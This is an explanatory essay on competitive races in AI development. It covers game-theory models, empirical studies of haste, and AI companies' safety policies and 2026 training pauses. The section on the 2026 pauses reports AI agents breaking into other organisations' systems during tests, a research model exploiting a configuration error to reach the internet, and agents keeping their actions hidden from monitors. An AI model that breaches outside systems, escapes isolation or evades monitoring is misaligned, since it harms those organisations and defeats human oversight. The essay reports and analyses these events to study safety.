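If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it takes just enough risk to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can overtake only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The runner-up prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of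 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the probability of disaster is 90 percent.

The table applies these formulas to two teams.

| | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Publishing every team's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own when μ and e are both low, but more dangerous in some other cases.

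Unlike in the earlier case, adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and about 1 percent for five.

The argument for ignorance depends heavily on the model's assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. A team that learns it is just behind can therefore go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up a little safety. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which luck also affects the result, so a small lead improves a team's odds but doesn't guarantee a win. That model describes states, but companies face the same choice between safety and speed.

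In this version, rivals still cut safety drastically when they discover that they are close, but they compete less when they discover that they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is usually less risky than private knowledge, unless small leads nearly decide the race. AI research involves a good deal of luck, such as which training method happens to work, so the original result only weakly supports secrecy.

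### Racing for a prize that may not be worth winning

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, winning is never worse for a team than everyone being destroyed, and no team considers staying out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that may expect success itself to leave them worse off. These firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety.

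When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share of them on speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

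Suppose a company would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 60 if it won the race safely, and the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. Winning is then worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 100 = −20. But a company that stays out while a rival wins can expect −50. If joining gives it an even chance of winning, it can expect −35, so it joins. Every company would have been better off if no one had built AGI, because each would have ended up at zero. In this example, the company would stay out only if its joining raised the chance of catastrophe above about 62 percent, and one more firm in a crowded race is unlikely to raise it that much.

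*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using methods for valuing financial options. It uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose money.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, but it makes AGI more dangerous when the number is above it. A likely reason is that a firm that expects a good prize wants to survive to enjoy it and spends part of any extra money on safety, while a firm that races only because others do has less to protect. Restricting access to chips could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few competitors. It is hard to say which case applies to AI today,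 because the critical number depends on the size of the prize and of the danger, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

Companies may race because they want to beat one another, or because each ignores the danger it creates for the rest. A policy that deals with one cause may leave the other in place. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these causes. He models what he calls the takeoff period, from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

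Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable. Each also devotes 5 percent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. The danger rises with capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. Going slower means reaching each level of capability with more safety knowledge and staying at that level for more months.

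Gan asks how much another month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a company accepted it. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept a month that reduced it by 0.25 percentage points, which is the cost of receiving their profits a month later. A company deciding alone requires a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, and π, which Gan sets at a half, is the prize's share of what the industry would be worth at the end. The parameter κ measures how much a head start improves a company's chance of winning the prize. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

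With three companies, the total is about 8.3 percentage points, or 33 times what they would require under the common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points. Another 0.5 arises because each company ignores the harm to the other two, and the remaining 0.25 is the ordinary loss from waiting.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
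| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures illustrate a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan took two inputs, the 18 months and the 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability. The other rows are the model's results, which show what would change if that scenario were true. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code.

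The common rule in the table is close to a halt, since the companies spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on capability. They still finish in under six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, which makes it about 2,900 times larger after 69 months. Investors probably would not keep paying for such growth while the models barely improved. The rule is also best only for the three companies. It leaves out what customers would gain from getting better AI sooner and what people outside the companies would lose in a catastrophe.

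How much Gan attributes to each of the two causes depends on which one he removes first, because they multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it adds will respond three times as strongly to any reward for speed, including the prize.

| Chance of catastrophe when racing | Part of the extra risk due to the contest, if he removes it first | If he removes it second | Average |
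|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the danger that each company ignores therefore matters slightly more on average than the contest. Below about 12 percent, impatience and the ignored danger would push companies past the assumed speed even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent. He reasonably argues that the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but that leaves the true figure very uncertain.

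The results are also sensitive to other inputs. With two companies instead of three, racing companies use 11 percent of computing power for capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, they use all the computing power not reserved for safety, and the chance is 81 percent. If the contest is half as decisive, the chance of catastrophe with three companies falls to 49 percent. In nearly all of Gan's variations, development is much slower and safer under a common rule than in a race, but the size of the difference varies a lot.

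One company can achieve only part of this by slowing down alone. If it adopts the 0.06 percent share, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect rivals to slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and when the prize is small, rivals can respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

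### Releasing too early or too late

After training a model, a company must still decide when to release it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first and decide later. Testing gives an imperfect indication of whether the system is safe. Release reveals whether it is, and the firm can then withdraw an unsafe system, but it pays for only part of the damage already done. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market, for example because users' data may help it improve the product and customers may find it troublesome to switch.

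Two competing firms would sometimes earn more if both waited to release their systems, but each releases early to avoid losing the market to the other. This is more likely when their systems are similar. If both are built the same way and one is safe, the other is safe too, so each firm faces a working competitor. If the systems are unrelated, a firm with a safe system may find that its rival's has failed, leaving it the whole market even if it had waited. This result is relevant to AI developers because they use similar methods.

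Fear of missing out can also lead firms to release early. In some cases, each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait, and would release if it expected the other to release. Both outcomes are then stable, and the firms may end up in the worse one, where both release early, only because each worries that the other will.

Competition can also make firms wait too long. When testing reveals little, the only way to learn whether a technology is safe may be to use it, and each firm would like its rival to go first. For example, a maker of self-driving cars might wait to see whether a rival's cars crash. Choi and colleagues find that as a technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from releasing it too early to experimenting too little. At still higher risk, no firm releases early, with or without competition. These results depend on a firm being able to withdraw an unsafe system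 before it does further harm. A firm may be unable to do that if a model copies itself to other computers or its parameters are public.

### When racing stops

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two firms that each decide when to stop development for good. In the model, the hazard grows as the more advanced firm continues development and disappears only when both have stopped.

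A firm weighs the extra profit from further development against the risk of disaster. If another month would raise all its later profits by 3 percent and carry a 1 percent chance of disaster, it continues. If the chance were 4 percent, it would prefer to stop, provided that its rival stopped too. When each firm can see immediately what the other does, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will no longer have a reason to continue. Competition may still push development further than a single firm would have taken it.

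When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each would rather stop second, because the first to stop may lose ground for months before its rival follows. If the delay is long enough, the firms may race until disaster strikes. If it is short enough, they always stop eventually, but they overshoot by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. If each thinks it quite likely that the other will never stop, both race until disaster. At moderate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race forever, and at high levels, endless racing becomes very unlikely. Detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped doesn't always help, because a firm then loses less by continuing until it has confirmation. At moderate levels of trust, a modest improvement in detection can therefore make an early stop harder to achieve,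 although a large enough improvement makes it possible again.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how close their rivals are, which can frighten them into taking risks. Teams in Fudenberg and Koh's model instead learn whether a rival has stopped, which makes it safer for them to stop.

A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can adjust their speed instead of stopping for good. Safety methods improve at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's capability exceeds what those methods can handle. The outcome depends on the risk of disaster, the speed of safety progress and the firms' current profits. Firms race when these are low and keep pace with safety when they are high, and in between either can happen. Current profits matter because a firm that is doing well has more to lose from a disaster. If firms can hide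 new capabilities until they release a product, restraint becomes harder to sustain.

High risk therefore rules out endless racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues may race even when they expect to lose. The main difference is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and responding to each other, so one that slows down can expect its rival to do the same. AI companies can see each other's products but not most of what happens in training, so their situation is somewhere between the two models. Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful result also requires firms to recognise the danger. A high risk will not slow the leading company if it believes the risk is small.

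### Testing the assumptions

Many models of technology races have a single winner, so they don't describe an industry where several companies sell leading AI systems. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait for clearer regulation. They cite arguments that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. EMI, for example, sold the first CT scanners but lost the market to later entrants. If arriving first is worth little, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for it.

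Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may be a continuing race to stay ahead, with no finish line. Companies in such a race still have a reason to hurry while they are close together, but one with a large lead can be more careful. A single winner becomes more plausible if AI begins to improve itself quickly. A company that expects there to be a single winner will race to become it, even if that expectation turns out to be wrong.

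The models also assume that safety work slows a team down. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety takes one unit off a team's score. Real research can improve both safety and speed, as training on human judgements did. But even when safety work succeeds, racing companies may use some of the improvement to go faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power each company puts into safety from 5 to 25 percent, the companies raise the share they put into capability from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, or to 4.1 percent if a common rule also limits speed.

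The case for slowing down depends on using the extra time to learn more about safety. In Gan's model, if safety knowledge doesn't grow, delay only lengthens the time that people live with dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

The most questionable assumption in these models may be that a disaster hurts every developer equally and that nobody else's losses matter. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, note that *Racing to the Precipice* gives all firms the same payoff in a disaster, which they suggest would fit an accident that led governments to ban the technology completely. Many accidents would hurt some developers more than others. An airline whose plane crashes usually loses passengers to other airlines, and an AI company that expected to lose customers in the same way would have more reason to be careful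 than these models allow.

Teams that lose the race can also cause accidents. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft of the work on luck and information, models a race in which the losing teams' precautions affect the chance of disaster. In this model, the race became more dangerous as safety depended more on the losers, because teams that fall behind tend to be the ones that cut corners, and each team relies on the others to be careful.

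An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who don't own an AI company. Suppose it would cost all the developers together $5 trillion and everyone else $500 trillion. Even if the developers acted as a single company, they would take into account only about 1 percent of the damage. Models that include only the harm to competitors therefore understate how far the industry might exceed the right speed, and they overstate how much a merger or an agreement between companies would solve.

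### When safety sells

One objection to all these models is that customers want safe products. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, set out the standard economic argument. If customers know how safe a product is, they pay less for a dangerous one or don't buy it. A company that releases a dangerous product may also damage its reputation, face lawsuits or provoke stricter regulation. With perfect information and well-functioning markets, these pressures would lead companies to spend the right amount on safety.

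To add this to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, suppose a team recovers a fraction b of what it loses by taking precautions through extra sales, whose revenue it can spend on going faster. The team's score becomes c − (1 − b)s, and its choice of safety becomes s = μ/(ne(1 − b)). With μ = 1, e = 1 and b = 0.5, two teams each choose complete safety (s = 1) instead of 0.5, and four each choose 0.5 instead of 0.25. If the extra sales made up for the whole loss, the teams would have no reason to cut safety.

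The size of b depends on what customers can see and whom an accident would hurt. Passengers can't check an aircraft's software. Askell and colleagues expect buyers of advanced AI to face a worse version of this problem, because even experts struggle to explain why a neural network made a particular decision. Customers also have less reason to pay to prevent harm to other people. When Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, the people at risk included pedestrians and other drivers.

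Askell and colleagues regard a purely profit-seeking developer as a worst case, since managers and employees also care about what their products do to people. They add that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can help make that true. But an employee who cares about safety has to persuade a manager who is worried about a rival's next release, which is easier when customers will notice the added safety. Customers may never notice precautions against a rare catastrophe, so b is close to zero for those precautions, and the four teams in the example stay near 0.25.

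## What evidence is there that racing costs safety?

Race models show how competition could make developers less careful, but not how much it does in practice, and good evidence on that is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists competitive pressure as one reason companies may put too little into managing risks. It also reports that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that there is little evidence so far on how well such measures work. The best measurements of how racing affects careful work come from biology.

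### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which other scientists use to understand diseases and design drugs. The first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether this makes teams careless. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. Their main sample has 20,434 structures from 1993 to 2018, each the first of its protein in the archive.

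Hill and Stein combined three of the scores into one measure of quality. The first is resolution, the size of the smallest detail the X-ray data can show. The second measures how well the finished model predicts data that the team held back while building it, and the third counts the parts of the protein that are bent at implausible angles in the model. None of them depends on how important the protein is or how well the paper reads.

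No archive records how much competition a team expected. Hill and Stein therefore used the number of citations a structure was likely to attract as a proxy, because proteins likely to be cited more should draw more teams. They predicted citations from facts that scientists knew before they started, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein. The table compares proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th. The last column is based on Hill and Stein's regression estimates and compares structures by the same lead researcher.

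| Promising proteins compared with unpromising ones | All researchers | Same lead researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another team was working on the same structure | 3.8 percentage points higher, from about 6 percent | – |
| Time from collecting the data to submitting the structure | About 2.4 months shorter | About 1.5 months shorter, but not statistically significant |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.5 standard deviations lower |

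A drop of 0.7 standard deviations would move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to about the bottom quarter. Some of that gap exists because different laboratories choose different proteins, but most of it remains among projects led by the same person. The evidence that scientists did worse work on the most contested proteins is stronger than the evidence that they did it faster.

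Promising proteins might have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. But when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecules, the quality gap shrank only from 0.7 to 0.6 standard deviations. They also compared other researchers with *structural genomics* teams, which the US government funds to work out a wide variety of protein shapes. Only about 20 percent of these teams' structures appear in a journal, against more than 80 percent of everyone else's, so they lose little by coming second. If difficulty explained the whole gap, the quality of their work should fall about as much on promising proteins as other researchers' does, but it fell less. These teams may also have been better equipped for difficult proteins, so the comparison is good evidence that rivalry lowers quality, but not proof.

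In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to researchers from several fields. Those who thought a project was very competitive expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. These answers agree with the archive data, though people don't always do what they say in surveys.

Other teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Improving a structure usually takes a new experiment, which costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Scientists could repair the damage haste did in this field, but nobody can go back and release a technology more carefully after it has caused a catastrophe.

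Poor protein structures rarely hurt anyone, so the study measures care rather than safety. But it suggests that competition can make scientists less careful even without a profit motive. Many of the hurried scientists worked at universities on public grants, and they differed from the structural genomics teams mainly in how much they gained by coming first. A government laboratory that badly wanted to beat a rival might cut corners for the same reason.

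### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play competing companies. They analysed the choices of 338 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, 44 percent of them from South Africa and 11 percent from Poland. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

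Players who chose unsafe development risked a setback that would make them lose everything even if they won or tied. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Even in the 90 percent group, choosing unsafe development once could raise a player's expected score. If both players chose safe development throughout a nine-round race, they would tie and earn 59 points each. A player who switched to unsafe development for a single round would win outright, with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and could expect about 99 points.

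Participants often chose unsafe development, and did so about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent. Those who took bigger gambles in a separate test were no more likely to choose it. The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance.

The finding in the paper's title comes from an analysis of 2,888 choices after the first round, which Fernández Domingos and Han had not registered in advance. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. When the race was level, the odds that a player who had just chosen safe development would switch to unsafe development were almost twice as high if their opponent had just chosen unsafe development.

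The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each additional step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, which would turn a 50 percent chance into a 57 percent chance. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the calculation left out what players had done in the first round. It also may not hold for players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, because among them, those who were ahead seem to have been slightly more likely to choose unsafe development again. The paper's title claims more than these results can support.

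Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who adopt successful strategies. The most successful players began with an unsafe choice when the maximum risk was 60 percent and a safe one when it was 90 percent, and in both cases they then copied their opponent. If real competitors also tend to copy each other, the first few moves in a race could matter a great deal.

Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so measuring how much of the risk-taking came from competition would require a second group working alone for the same rewards. The game also differs from business in ways that could make companies either more or less cautious than the players. A chief executive has a board, lawyers, regulators and a long-standing reputation to consider, which should encourage more caution than a short game between strangers. But players bore the full consequences of a setback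 themselves, which an AI company would not. Of the experiment's results, imitation probably applies best to AI development, because developers can see when a rival releases a model early and can respond.

### Weaker promises and less disclosure

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

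This is about as direct as evidence of competitive pressure gets, since both companies wrote their rivals' behaviour into their own safety rules. Anthropic's condition resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The argument for the condition is the same one Anthropic gives for building frontier AI, that careful developers should be at the front. But several developers with such a rule could all keep going for the same reason. Both revisions changed what the companies had promised to do later, and neither stopped or slowed any training at the time.

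Testing also showed signs of haste. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to look for dangerous abilities in new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts could be true, and outsiders cannot tell how many problems the shorter tests missed.

Companies have also disclosed less about their models. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on how much they publish about things like training data, computing power and how people use their products. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the 2025 edition asked new questions and added some secretive companies. Companies may withhold information for reasons other than competition,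 for example because they face copyright lawsuits over their training data.

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish less about how they build their models but more about how they try to control them. Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and the one it released in August 2026 ran to 186 pages. After the incidents of that summer, OpenAI described its internal safeguards in much more detail than before.

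### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, both companies repeatedly interrupted their work for safety reasons. Some interruptions affected *pretraining*, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Others affected *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which the model is rewarded for good results.

| | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
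|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Several weeks | Lower-risk training and new releases |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Sales of released models |
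| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Until a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November | Work on the successor |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the pretraining | Smaller-scale research |

#### The summer

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for OpenAI's first pause. Its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and its forthcoming model, Astra, showed signs that it could carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. Before the break-in, OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which models could use tools. It used the pause to extend its monitoring and isolate its training systems from the internet, and reported "great cost and delays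 to frontier research". The new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

The company restarted the largest run on 28 August. When it published *Path to Astra* (2026) four days later, it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but Astra went on sale in early September, so customers probably waited weeks rather than months.

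Anthropic did not match the pause. In mid-August it announced that its most capable models would not need one as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had learned in July that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

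OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the competing pressures at a briefing during the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that he spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and of preparing for similar development outside OpenAI.

#### September and October

OpenAI's second pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI announced the pause within hours of disclosing that it was also investigating its agents' unexpected behaviour on US government websites, as Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports. It expected to need more pauses as the technology advanced.

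OpenAI used its 11-day pause in training to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found unknown flaws in widely used software, and ways to escape from isolated systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. This is some of the best evidence that slowing down improved safety, because the company found serious weaknesses that its normal work had missed.

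How much safety it added is harder to judge. During a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified this by late October.

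Anthropic, a competitor, launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the middle of the pause, according to *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (Reuters, September 2026).

OpenAI decided around the same time not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI later called the decision a postponement so that it had more time to meet its safety criteria. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after news of the decision, which suggests the company repaired or replaced the model fairly quickly. No rival announced that it would hold back a model in response.

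#### November

Anthropic's delay in November is different, because no incident prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had decided to require better security and *alignment* (making a model behave as its developers intend) before training its next generation of models. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

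Besides spending time on the effort, the company has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would make up for some, but not most, of the delay.

Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors who want new models quickly. That is the outlet's interpretation, and Amodei has not ruled out a longer wait later.

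OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing limits on how capable AI systems should become, but they did not announce a matching delay. The companies may soon face a harder choice. More than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions told Axios in November about models that are more capable than any yet released and harder to control in internal tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the options under debate include keeping such models inside the companies and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has announced that it will take either step for its whole next generation of models.

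### Self-restraint or damage control?

On a hopeful reading, companies can restrain themselves even in a close race. OpenAI stopped valuable training while it was preparing to sell shares, and then withheld a finished model. Anthropic delayed its next model days after it joined the stock market. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic, whose shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's rise is weak evidence because the share price had already swung widely since its debut, but it does count against the idea that investors always demand speed.

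The sceptical reading is that companies slow down only after a visible failure or when the public is watching, and much of the timing fits. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, detected the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own models. OpenAI extended its monitoring afterwards, although it could have paid to do so earlier. A source told Axios that the incident had changed how AI companies thought about growing safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Anthropic weakened its pledge in February, months before these incidents, when it was under much less pressure to be cautious.

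Anthropic's November delay fits the sceptical reading less well, but the delay alone does not show why the company acted. Amodei made his announcement after months of incidents across the industry, when politicians and experts were pressing developers to slow down. Anthropic might have delayed because it had learned something about the danger, because it feared regulation, or because its employees were worried.

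If OpenAI believed in June that its isolated systems were secure, then pausing in July after a visible failure was a sensible response to new information, with or without publicity. The sceptical reading holds only if the company had good reason to worry earlier and carried on because of its rivals. The gaps in its monitoring suggest this but don't prove it, because people also overlook risks when nobody is hurrying them.

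Self-interest explains some of the restraint. Businesses will not trust a model that ignores the limits they set, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have been a poor product as well as a dangerous one. Anthropic has an obvious reason to protect its models' parameters from theft. The best evidence of a company's restraint would be precautions that protect outsiders and bring the company no benefit. Clear examples are hard to find among these pauses, because almost every measure also protected the company's reputation or property.

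The delays are also small compared with the overall pace, so a company can pause several times a year and still move faster than it did before. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

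Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which its good practices attract employees and customers, and competitors copy those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that this sometimes works, but objects that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are inadequate. The evidence on copying is mixed so far. OpenAI and Anthropic each tightened their controls after the summer's incidents, but neither matched the other's longest delay.

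To choose between the two readings, we would need to know what a non-commercial developer would have done with the same models and information. A public laboratory with no customers or rivals might have monitored every test from the beginning, because the extra 20 percent of computing power would not have cost it any sales. In that case, commercial pressure would deserve much of the blame for the summer's incidents. But the laboratory might also have left the same gaps because its staff had not foreseen what the models would do, and then competition would have made little difference.

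The same problem arises with the length of the pauses. Two weeks looks short compared with a public laboratory that would have stopped for six months, but responsible compared with one that would have kept the incident secret and carried on. Hill and Stein could compare their hurried scientists with others who did the same work under less pressure, but there is no such group at the frontier of AI. Switzerland's public model, Apertus, is too far behind for its makers to face these decisions.

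Researchers could look for an effect of competition on safety by comparing how long the same company tests different models. If a developer tests for less time when a rival is about to release a model, and for longer when it has a comfortable lead, competition is probably the reason. Researchers would need to know when testing began and ended for many models, and which problems testers found and the company chose to accept. Developers have these records but usually publish only the release date and selected results.

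## Are public programmes safer?

A government has reasons to handle a dangerous technology more carefully than a company would. If an accident kills its citizens, the survivors can vote it out of office, whereas a company can ignore much of the harm it does to strangers. Taxes pay for the work, so a year's delay doesn't lose customers or frighten investors. A government can also stop a project by order, while a company that gave up its main product would probably go bankrupt. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme after 26 years, and the military then destroyed its stocks.

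Public programmes have a worse safety record than this argument suggests. Governments ran many of the most dangerous projects of the twentieth century, and some governments exposed thousands of people to radiation or disease and hid it for years.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group in Berkeley, California, to work out how to design an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction would spread and destroy nearly all life. Hans Bethe, another member, soon concluded that this could not happen, because the hot gas would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

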